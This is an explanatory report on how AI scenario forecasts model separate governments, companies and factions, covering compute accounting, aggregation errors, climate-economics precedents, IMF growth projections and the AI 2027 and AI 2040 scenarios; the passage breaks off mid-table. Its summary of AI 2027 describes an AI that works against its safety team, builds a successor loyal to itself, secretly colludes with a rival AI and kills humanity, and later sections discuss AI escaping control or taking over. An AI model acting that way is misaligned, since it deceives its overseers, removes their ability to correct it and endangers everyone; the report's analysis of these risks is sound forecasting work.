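# Modelling Different National and Corporate Actors in AI Scenario Forecasts

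## What it means to model AI actors separately

An AI scenario describes how the technology, and the world around it, might change over the coming years. Modelling actors separately means giving each government or company in the scenario its own resources, aims, beliefs and limits, then working out events from what they decide and how they react to one another. Their decisions might include building data centres, training models, passing laws, stealing secrets, and signing or refusing treaties. Writers differ in how finely they divide the actors. Some track a single figure for the whole world, such as the number of AI chips in use. Others write about two rival countries, and a few include companies, ministries and factions that want different things and obstruct one another.

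### Scenarios, forecasts and actors

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range, that somebody can later score. A simple example is *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that includes no actors making decisions. Participants enter a median and quartiles for one number, and the site plans to settle the answer at the end of 2028.

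At the other extreme, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are based on two variables: whether AI-automated research brings fast or gradual progress, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete.

Some of the best-known work falls in between. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells one story month by month, with two endings. Its pace of AI progress in 2027 is roughly the authors' median guess, though they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. (The same group's later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction.) They are less confident about later parts of the story. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027, AI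 speeds up AI research, forecasting errors compound, and governments become harder to predict too. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group's tabletop exercise, a structured game in which people play the actors and decide turn by turn, starts in April 2027 of the story. The team sees that as the last point at which its predictions are anywhere close to robust, because it expects major governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

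In this report, an actor is a state, company or other body whose decisions a scenario represents separately. Whether a body counts as an actor depends on how the scenario treats it, not on how important it is. Britain's government is an actor if the writer works out what it would do, but not if the writer only mentions that it is angry. An AI system can also be an actor, once a scenario gives it goals and choices of its own. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest current capability. A developer's lag is the time by which its best model trails the leader's.

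### Compute and the H100-equivalent

Compute means the specialised computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Chips vary so much in power that a plain count of them says little, so researchers convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the processing performance of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia sells for AI work. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets out the conversion. Chipmakers publish a figure called total processing performance, about 15,800 for the H100, and a stock of chips in H100e is

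H100e = Σ (number of chips of type *i* × performance of type *i*) ÷ 15,800.

Dean leaves out any chip with a performance below 4,000, about a quarter of an H100, or with too little performance for its size.

The conversion can change a picture a good deal. In *AI 2027*, China adds three batches of chips in the year to mid-2026: 60,000 smuggled top-end Nvidia units worth 450,000 H100e, two million of Huawei's 910C chips worth 800,000, and about a million weaker legal imports worth 250,000. Just over three million chips come to 1.5 million H100e, and the smuggled 2% of them supply 30% of the total. (These are the scenario's assumptions, not counts.)

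H100e measures equipment, while the work of training a model is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and Dean assumes that developers get 40% of that theoretical speed. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 29 days to do the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. FLOP fits training best. Memory speed also matters for running finished models, and Dean uses it instead when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run at once.

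### Four kinds of uniformity

A modeller who does not separate actors assumes that they are alike in some respect, and there are at least four ways they could differ.

Aggregate models make the most sweeping assumption, treating the world or an industry as a single unit. Dean's starting projection, for example, is that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million. A total like this doesn't show which actors are gaining on others. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, appeared to be growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI adds that the evidence is too thin for stable trendlines.

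A modeller can instead assume one typical company and copy it, as in "five frontier developers each triple their compute every year and release a new model every six months." Unlike a world total, this allows for competition, since the five firms can race, undercut one another or agree to stop. However, it leaves out any differences between the firms.

Treating a country as a unitary actor means modelling it as a single decision-maker rather than representing its ministries, firms and voters separately. A forecaster might write, for example, "China decides to double its AI spending in response to American export controls." Political scientists routinely model countries this way. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does so to predict the strategies of superpowers and middle powers. Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China that have some leverage over AI but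 no leading frontier developer.

The last assumption is that different actors have the same aims, for example that the United States and China both want superintelligence first and differ only in how many chips they have. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose of *AI 2027*, reasons this way in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that whoever is on course to get superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and whoever is on course to come second has a strong incentive to do something drastic beforehand. In this argument, incentives depend on an actor's position in the race, so if the two countries swapped positions, they would swap moves too.

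*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. This is similar to assuming that all actors want the same things, but it is a separate assumption, since actors could want quite different things and still get whatever their capabilities allow.

A modeller can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the rest. World totals, typical companies and unitary countries are choices about how many decision-makers to model. Shared aims are a choice about what the decision-makers want, so adding more decision-makers does not remove that assumption. A simulation with twenty companies and ten governments still has shared aims if all thirty are trying to maximise the same thing.

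### Four ways in which actors differ

When a scenario has more than one actor, the modeller has to say how they differ. It helps to keep each actor's resources, aims, beliefs and constraints separate from one another.

An actor's resources are the compute, money, skilled staff, data and electricity it can use. Compute needs careful counting because an actor may use chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it, and estimates use separately for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

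An actor's aims are what it is trying to bring about. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, contrasts three approaches. The United States uses tools such as export controls and investment screening. China's state-led model builds AI into surveillance, defence and industrial strategy while leaving selected room for private firms. The European Union focuses on fundamental rights, risk-based regulation and digital sovereignty, and also has industrial ambitions. These policies are only evidence of aims, because two governments could restrict the same technology for unrelated reasons.

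Beliefs cover what an actor thinks AI will be able to do, how soon, and what its rivals are doing. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports that many leaders of frontier labs expect scaling laws to keep holding, meaning that performance will continue to improve predictably with more data, larger models and more compute. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. A finance minister who doubts this will budget differently from one who accepts it, even if both want the same things for their country. Beliefs also depend on access to information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) warns that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on.

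Constraints stop an actor from using its resources as it wants. They include law, investors and chip supply. Export controls limit which chips a Chinese company may buy, however rich it is, and Dean estimates that China's domestically made chips are about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Investors limit American companies less formally. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* argues that developers have to turn their models into products to pay for research, so the best capabilities are likely to stay fairly public. If that is correct, this constraint on companies also affects what governments believe, because officials can see which capabilities the companies have.

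The columns matter because outsiders usually see only what an actor does. A company that does not start a larger training run may lack the chips or prefer to use them to serve customers. Its managers may think that larger models are no longer worthwhile, or a regulator may have told them to wait. All four explanations fit this behavior, but they lead to different predictions about what the company will do if chips become cheaper, for example.

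### *AI 2027* and its cast

The running example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, because it describes in unusual detail who does what. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had earlier done governance research at OpenAI. He and his co-authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They discarded the result and started over many times, and they drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants.

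The leading actor is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds the world's largest data centres and uses its models for AI research, so that each generation helps to make the next. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. By July 2027 they see that they are losing and press for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain. In China, the General Secretary has long been suspicious of software companies, but in mid-2026 he yields to hawks in the Communist Party and begins to nationalise AI research. The best researchers and a growing share of the chips go into a collective under a company called DeepCent. China is still short of compute, and in February 2027 its intelligence services steal the trained parameters of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks and adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's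 security team, but the President, advised by technology executives, declines to nationalise the company. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and its safety researchers find signs that the model is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The scenario then has two endings, each of which begins with a 6–4 committee vote. In one, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal under cover of a sham peace treaty, and in 2030 their joint successor kills humanity. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent line of models. The President gives OpenBrain most of the compute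 of five trailing American companies, and the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty under which the Chinese system betrays its own government. Humanity survives, with a small group of people in control of the AIs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't rely on a single world total for AI compute. Dean starts with one but divides it among owners and users, and the scenario's plot depends on that division. In August 2027, for example, China has a tenth of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain alone has a fifth.

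AI 2027 gives the leading company specific traits and treats the companies behind it as typical. The leader, OpenBrain, has a worried safety team, a chief executive who feigns neutrality, and employees whose protests stop the White House from replacing that executive. Its American competitors are all assigned the same range for how far they lag and, for most of the story, the same interests. DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, partly to avoid singling out a real firm.

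The scenario models some countries in more detail than others. In the American government, cabinet members disagree about nationalisation, Congress sends subpoenas, and the endings diverge only on whether two committee members change their minds. China has hawks, doves and people worried about AI safety, who influence the General Secretary, but conflict among them doesn't decide either ending. Most other states appear as a group. America's allies are at first uninformed, then outraged, and later demand a pause at summits. Inference Magazine complains that the scenario casts them as "background extras". The authors deliberately treat the hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as a single agent, arguing that the copies have nothing like the internal factions of a human organisation.

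In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments have largely the same aims, and their leaders reach many of the same conclusions. China seeks an arms-control treaty and the United States does not, mostly because China is behind, though by the end the General Secretary also fears China's own AI. Aims differ more within the American project, where officials worry that OpenBrain wants something other than the national interest, and the AIs' aims differ from everyone's. Inference Magazine disputes the aims the scenario gives the governments. It argues that great powers want a stable balance and would find a decisive advantage frightening even if it were their own, so no American committee would be "jubilant" at the prospect, as the one in the story is. The compute figures can't settle this dispute, because a reader could accept every number in the scenario and still expect the President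 to choose differently.

### The tasks in order

Building a model with separate actors involves roughly the following steps, though later steps often require the modeller to revisit earlier ones.

1. Fix the question, and check whether separating the actors could change the answer.
2. Choose the cast: which countries, companies and internal factions make decisions, and which stay in the background.
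3. Divide compute among them at a stated date, keeping owners apart from users.
4. Establish what each government is trying to do, what it believes about AI, and what limits it.
5. Do the same for each company, including its investors and suppliers.
6. Write reaction rules, which state what an actor does in response to what others do, and calculate where they lead when the rivals are unequal.
7. Play out the decisions that no rule settles, with people or language models in the roles.
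8. Combine the actors' choices into whole scenarios and run a sensitivity analysis, measuring how much the output changes when the assumptions change.
9. Turn what can be tested into dated forecasts about particular actors, and score them when the dates come.

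## When separate actors change a projection

Modelling actors separately takes work, so it makes sense to check first whether it could change the projection. That depends on how each actor's resources and actions combine to produce the outcome. Some outcomes are sums, such as the total electricity used by AI data centres. The date when an AI system can first do a particular job depends on the fastest developer, while the chance of certain accidents depends heavily on the least careful one. Other questions are about distribution, such as which countries gain the most income. An average across actors often works well for sums, at least over a short period, but tends to work less well for the rest.

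### Averages, leaders and accidents

Suppose two developers each start with 50 units of compute. One triples its stock every year and the other grows by a factor of 1.5. The average growth factor is 2.25, and a modeller who applies it to both developers gets 100 × 2.25³ = 1,139 units after three years. The true total is

50 × 3³ + 50 × 1.5³ = 1,350 + 169 = 1,519,

which is a third higher. The average is exactly right for the first year, when the total goes from 100 to 225. By then, however, the faster developer holds two-thirds of the compute, so its growth rate counts for more. The total grows by a factor of 2.5 in the second year and 2.7 in the third.

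The size of this error depends on the gap between the growth rates and the length of the forecast. If the two developers grew by factors of 2.5 and 2 a year, a projection from their average growth rate would be only 4% too low after three years. Projecting developers separately can also make the total too high. When chip factories limit the world's supply, one developer's extra chips come out of another's order, so adding up projections from each company's past growth rate gives more chips than the factories can make. For a question like Metaculus's on world compute at the start of 2028, a world total is probably the better starting point.

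The averaged model is a poor guide to the leader. In the example, the faster developer has 1,350 units of compute after three years, while the averaged model has two developers with about 570 each. If some capability requires a single developer to have 1,000 units, the leader reaches it after 2.7 years and the averaged developers after 3.7. Pooling all the compute, as if the world had one developer, gives 2.8 years, which is nearly right only by coincidence. If the capability required 200 units, the pooled date would be too early (0.9 years instead of 1.3), and if it required 10,000, it would be too late (5.7 years instead of 4.8).

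Giving every developer the average accident risk can produce about the right overall risk but a badly wrong estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a fifth has a 10% chance. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 13.5%. Giving all five the average risk of 2.8% produces 13.2%. If the four careful developers then sign a safety standard that halves their risk, and the fifth refuses, the true chance falls only to 11.8%, but the averaged model gives 8.1%. The averaged model overstates the benefit because most of the risk comes from the developer that didn't sign.

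### Why developers tend to succeed or fail together

A forecaster who models several developers has to decide how strongly their outcomes are correlated. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of reaching some capability by a certain date. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all five succeed or none does, it is 20%. Correlation changes this probability even though the expected number of successful developers is one in both cases.

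The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and one way to capture this is to model the shared cause explicitly. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods are good enough. If they are, each developer has a 40% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and if they aren't, nobody succeeds. Each developer still has a 20% chance overall, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%.

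AI developers are likely to be fairly strongly linked. Many buy chips from Nvidia, and even those that design their own mostly depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan would set nearly all of them back. They also build on the same published methods, such as the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017 and which almost all leading language models use. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

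Developers also copy finished models. One can train its own model on a rival's outputs, or build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), says cheaper training methods and open releases helped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba narrow the gap with American ones despite export controls. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals a model from an American developer.

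Shared chips and methods affect whether anyone succeeds by a given date, while copying mostly affects how soon others follow. Copying can therefore shorten a leader's advantage without making the first success come any earlier. Other factors make developers' progress less correlated. An export control hurts Chinese companies and may help American ones, and two companies bidding for the same engineers can't both hire them. A sensible default might be to assume strong correlation within a country and somewhat weaker correlation between American and Chinese companies, but I know of no good measurement of either.

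### The precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have already faced this problem. They use integrated assessment models, which *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* defines as approaches that combine knowledge from several fields in one consistent framework. One of the earliest was William Nordhaus's DICE, which treats the world as a single economy that divides its output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions. According to *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, a National Bureau of Economic Research overview, DICE has only 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code in its simplest version, and simulates a thousand years in five seconds.

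Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, split the world into ten regions in their RICE model. They wanted regional detail, but their main reason was that nations, not the United Nations, decide energy policy. They could then compare a world with no controls, one in which all countries cut emissions efficiently together, and one in which each country pursues its own interest. Cooperation produced much larger cuts than self-interest did. Efforts also differed substantially between countries, and rich countries were possibly the main losers from cooperation. A model that treats the world as a single actor can't produce any of these findings, because it can't represent cooperation or differences between countries.

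Nordhaus and Yang grouped similar countries into regions instead of modelling all of the roughly 200 separately. They then divided each region's benefit from slower climate change by the number of countries in it. One region contains 38 medium-sized countries. If a cut by one of them costs 1 and brings the region benefits worth 10, that country counts only 10/38, or about 0.26, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't make the cut. A single government for the region would count all 10 and make it. The grouping keeps the incentive to free-ride without requiring 38 separate sets of equations.

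Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, went further and divided each of 12 regions into fifths by income. They then varied who suffers the damage. In their illustration, one group earns $4,000 per person, an equally large group earns $40,000 per person, and climate change destroys 5% of their combined income, or $2,200 for each pair of people. If damage is proportional to income, the poorer person loses $200 and the richer one $2,000. If it is inversely proportional, the richer person loses $200 and the poorer one $2,000, which is half their income.

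The effect on policy depended almost entirely on this choice. With proportional damage, the optimal carbon price was very close to that of the model without income groups. With inversely proportional damage, it rose to about the level that model gives under the assumptions of the Stern Review, a British government report that gave far more weight to future generations than Nordhaus did. Dennig and colleagues had kept Nordhaus's weights, so the increase came from the distribution of damage alone. Even in the middle case, where everyone in a region loses the same amount of money, bringing the carbon price back down would require a 65% tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally within each region.

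This happens because a dollar matters more to a poor person. Under Nordhaus's settings, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $4,000 as to someone on $40,000. The average reflects the harm well enough when everyone loses the same percentage, but it misses nearly all of the harm when the poor lose most of the money. If a dollar counted the same for everyone, the distribution of damage would not affect the optimal price. The follow-up paper *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* confirms that merely representing inequality changes little if damages and the costs of cutting emissions are both proportional to consumption.

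Modelling more groups separately changes a projection only if the groups differ in something that affects the outcome and those differences don't cancel out when averaged.

### Economic models of AI

Epoch AI's main economic model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), is built much like DICE. In it, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute automates a larger share of the tasks people do, which raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. A single "social planner" makes all the spending decisions to maximize a representative household's long-run consumption.

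Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's default settings the planner should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. They compare this with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. The model also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With three optional settings that slow growth turned on, for research spillovers, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change jobs, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. Epoch AI, in its launch post, also called *GATE* (2025), recommends reading the model's results as a description of how the forces interact, not as precise predictions.

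It is unclear how much of this comes from having only one decision-maker. *GATE* uses a single planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures" and to keep the model solvable. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out competition in investment, market power, and companies' choices about when to release or hold back a capability. These omissions could bias the projection in either direction. A company that captures only part of the benefit of its research would invest less than the planner, while one that feared coming second might invest more or release sooner. In RICE's terms, GATE models only the cooperative case, with no self-interested case to compare it with.

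One of the optional brakes partly makes up for this by making the planner underestimate the return on research, to reflect benefits that leak to competitors and the wider economy. Nordhaus and Yang similarly divided benefits by the number of countries. When Potlogea and Ho had the planner give its research spending only a tenth of its true weight, investment in 2025 barely changed. Adding investor uncertainty reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They can't say which missing feature explains the remaining gap. It could be competition, but it could also be regulation, taxes or the cost of robots.

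Cerutti and colleagues ask who gains, so they need separate countries. They start with an assumed rise in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, and scale it for each region by three inputs. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI is well suited to affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is whether a region can get the chips, data and software. The formula for region *i*, with *b* as the benchmark country, is

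productivity gain *i* = (preparedness *i* × exposure *i*) ÷ (preparedness *b* × exposure *b*) × access *i* × productivity gain *b*.

In the sector that includes education, health care and construction, for example, exposure is 0.43 in China and 0.67 in the United States, and preparedness is 0.64 and 0.77. If both countries have full access, China's productivity gain in that sector is (0.43 × 0.64) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77), or 53% of America's. Most of the gap comes from exposure, because China is nearly as well prepared but has a smaller share of its workers in the relevant jobs.

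The economists then feed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which calculates investment, trade, prices and exchange rates. They project the following increases in GDP after ten years.

| Country group | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 3.2% | 1.1% |
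| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| World | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

In the high case, America gains twice as much as low-income countries. If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only half the access, their gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and America's gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the model, the dollar also loses some value against poorer countries' currencies, a result that a model with only one economy couldn't produce.

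These regions are modelled separately, but they make almost no decisions about AI. Cerutti and colleagues set access by hand, so the model doesn't simulate the American government deciding whether to restrict chips or the Chinese government responding. The paper's estimates of who gains therefore hold only for a given set of policies. They also depend on AI's total effect on productivity, which nobody knows. The two studies that bracket the paper's assumptions put that effect at 0.7% and 6.8% over ten years, and splitting the world into regions doesn't narrow that range.

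Later work looks more closely at distribution within countries and at how people actually use AI. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, use data on individual households, roughly as Dennig and colleagues split regions by income. They find that AI can narrow inequality by disrupting high-paid jobs while widening it through other channels in the same economy. Another IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimates savings in labour costs from five waves of data on how people use Anthropic's models. This improves on assuming use from job descriptions, although one company's customers may not resemble everyone else's. Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025) reports a larger, longer-term projection by the World Trade Organization, in which AI adds 12–13% to global GDP by 2040, possibly while widening the gap between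 countries.

### What splitting costs, and when to do it

Each new actor adds values that the forecaster has to estimate. Ten actors with five traits each need 50 values, plus 90 reactions if each actor can respond differently to each of the others. Few of these will have good data behind them. When Nordhaus and Yang split the world into regions, most studies of the cost of cutting emissions covered the United States and Europe, and they warned that estimates for other regions had low reliability. For climate damage, they used American parameters and assumed that each industry would suffer in the same way everywhere. Some of the differences among their regions therefore reflected only the mix of industries in each.

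Bigger models are also harder to check. NBER's overview notes that the more detailed ones are less transparent and can't be used for full uncertainty analyses, whereas a model that runs in five seconds can be run thousands of times with different inputs. Detail can also make a projection look better founded than it is. In the IMF results, the two groups of emerging economies differ by 0.2 percentage points in the high case, but each group's result is about two points lower in the low case, so I wouldn't rely on the order of the two groups.

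Splitting the world into separate actors can introduce an error. Suppose a modeller believes there is a 20% chance that anyone will reach a capability by some date. She then models five developers separately, gives each a 20% chance and ignores any correlation between them. Her forecast rises to 67% without any new evidence. If the developers really were independent, she should have given each a chance of only 4.4% to keep the total at 20%.

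A workable rule is to model an actor separately when there is some evidence about how it differs from the rest, and when that difference would change the projection by more than the uncertainty that would remain anyway. Testing the second condition takes little work: a forecaster can run the simple model, run it again with two actors set as far apart as the evidence plausibly allows, and compare the results. If the evidence is thin but the projection changes a lot, it is better to keep the actors separate and report a range, because an average would rest on an important assumption that readers couldn't see.

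The split needn't be complete either. *AI 2027* combines one detailed leader with several typical rivals, which is reasonable if the question is when the leader will reach a given point. The available data can also limit how finely a model separates actors. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* uses 57 regions or countries because that is the finest division for which data were available, particularly on the cost of cutting emissions.

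In the earlier example of two developers with 50 units each, modelling them separately raises the projected total compute in three years by a third. That difference is well within the margin of error if the modeller's estimate of the total could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, so separating them isn't worthwhile for projecting the total. But it also raises the leader's compute from 570 units to 1,350, a factor of 2.4, so a projection of what the leader could train should treat them separately.

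## Choosing which countries, companies and factions to include

The strongest candidates for separate inclusion in a scenario are governments, companies and factions that have some power over the outcome and a reason to use it differently from the actors they would otherwise be merged with. An actor may have that power because it holds a large share of something AI development needs, or because it can block others. Different behaviour is a weak reason for inclusion by itself. Iceland would surely disagree with the United States about some things, but few AI scenarios would turn out differently as a result. Power isn't always enough either, since a modeller can combine a country that has a vital factory with its ally if the two would make the same decisions about the factory.

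### Working from inputs to a cast

Starting with a list of inputs is easier than starting with a list of countries. Developers of advanced AI need chips, machines to make the chips, electricity, sites for data centres, money, researchers and legal permission. For each input, the modeller writes down who controls it and how long others would take to replace it. She then looks for a plausible decision on which the actor controlling the input would disagree with its closest ally. If she can't find one, she can model the two as one actor and note the assumption.

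The time it takes to replace a supplier matters because a supplier that stops deliveries doesn't disable the chips already installed. Suppose a developer's compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, the rate that Dean projects for the world. After two years without new chips, it would have about a fifth of the compute it would have had (1 ÷ 2.25²). If a replacement supplier takes four years to build, a cutoff could determine who wins a two-year race, but in a scenario that runs to 2040 it would mostly change when events happen.

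For the usual candidates, the test gives roughly these answers:

| Candidate | What it holds or can block | When to model it separately |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers and chip designers; export controls | Always |
| China | Its own leading developers, electricity, rare earths | Always |
| European Union | A large market and the rules for selling AI in it | When companies' products or customers matter |
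| Taiwan | Most of the factories that make the best AI chips | When the scenario is too short for others to replace them, or includes a conflict over the island |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the lithography machines that the best chips need | When new chip factories matter and it might refuse an American request |
| South Korea | Much of the world's high-end memory | When memory limits the supply of AI chips |
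| Gulf states | Money, energy and data centre sites | When they could choose between American and Chinese partners |
| Leading companies | Models, researchers and most day-to-day decisions | Unless a government has taken them over |
| Covert project | A small hidden stock of chips | When a treaty limits the open projects |

The Netherlands appears alongside the EU because the Dutch government licenses exports of the lithography machines used to make chips, while EU law sets rules for AI models sold in Europe. Scenarios about chip supply need the Netherlands and scenarios about product rules need the EU, but few of them need both.

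The label "middle power" can't replace the test. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), scholars of international relations still disagree about what the term means. Their classifications draw on military strength, regional influence, conduct in international institutions and how a country describes itself, none of which shows whether a country can hold up chip shipments. The test's results can also change during a scenario. Segal reports that the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, so a scenario that covers a decade should repeat the test partway through.

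### Superpowers, middle powers and the race

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens use a much simpler cast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, with only superpowers and middle powers. They assume that countries fail to set up any international arrangement capable of preventing dangerous AI, and then reason as follows:

1. AI takes over the main work of AI research. A country's progress in every field that matters strategically then depends on how good its best AI is at that research.
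2. The leader's advantage widens quickly, and the leader can turn it into overwhelming military power.
3. Each superpower therefore races to be first, because the winner could dominate all the others permanently.
4. If a trailing superpower can see that it is going to lose, it has one last chance to attack the leader's AI programme.

This leaves three outcomes: one superpower achieves permanent dominance, a trailing superpower's attack starts a major war, or somebody loses control of a powerful AI system and humanity dies out or can no longer decide its future. War becomes more likely if AI progress is easy to predict, or if the leading superpower can't hide its progress.

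Middle powers have little influence over how the superpowers develop AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding supplies, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat wouldn't be very convincing. The country would struggle to say exactly which AI development would trigger an attack, and it could carry out the threat only by starting a nuclear war.

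What remains is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The patron has to get there first, keep control of its AI and avoid war with its rivals. Even then, nothing obliges it to respect its ally's sovereignty. Suppose the chances of the first three are 60%, 70% and 80%, each given that the earlier ones have happened, and the patron then keeps its word half the time. The wager pays off in 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 17%, of cases. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

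Most of these conclusions rest on the premise that access to AI capability outweighs everything else. If that premise is false, a country with the second-best AI might still protect itself with nuclear weapons, factories and allies. It could then survive coming second, so it would have much less reason to start a war. The winner might also still need things from its allies, which would give those allies leverage. Forethought, a research group, suggests factories, robots and semiconductors as sources of such leverage, along with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The danger of losing control of an AI system depends less on the premise, because a system could escape its developer even if it would not have decided a war.

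The paper's treatment of suppliers is hard to reconcile with its focus on rapid progress. A delay of a few years is short by the standards of industrial policy, but it could be longer than the whole race. That is a reason to keep Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as actors in a scenario until the superpowers have working substitutes for what they supply. The three might still be unable to stop a race, because a superpower could threaten them or continue with the chips it already had.

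Two other assumptions are worth checking: that powerful AI by itself guarantees a race, and that the middle powers must act alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the superpowers with game theory and finds that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In a follow-up to the paper on LessWrong, eva b presents a plan for the middle powers to prevent superintelligence through a binding agreement, without assuming that the superpowers cooperate at first. Such a coalition could pass the inclusion test even if none of its members did.

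Amadori and colleagues give only a list of risks, not a detailed forecast, for a world in which AI progress levels off before AI can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control. Weaker AI might still produce disruptive weapons, including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Automation could concentrate power as unemployment rises, and persuasive AI could manipulate people on a huge scale. Amadori and colleagues consider democracies and middle powers especially exposed, middle powers because foreign companies would be automating their economies. Modelling only two types of actor no longer works well here, because countries with similar AI could fare very differently depending on their industries, laws and voters.

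### Who makes choices in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, drops the assumption that countries can't coordinate. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. The United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause the training of new models. Training resumes in 2030 with nearly all research open to view, and pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field.

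Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the Plan A scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that is in their interest. Kokotajlo likewise told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The scenario therefore needs a reason for China to agree, but not for America to make the offer. Chinese leaders agree because they also fear social disruption and loss of control, and because they are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them.

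The result is a conditional forecast of how events might go if the United States chose this policy. The authors also estimate how likely this choice and the other main ones are. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the figures below, which come from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. The chance of each plan happening is shown as the range of estimates from five of the authors. The last column is Lifland's estimate of the chance that AIs with the wrong goals don't take over if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029.

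| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of happening | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
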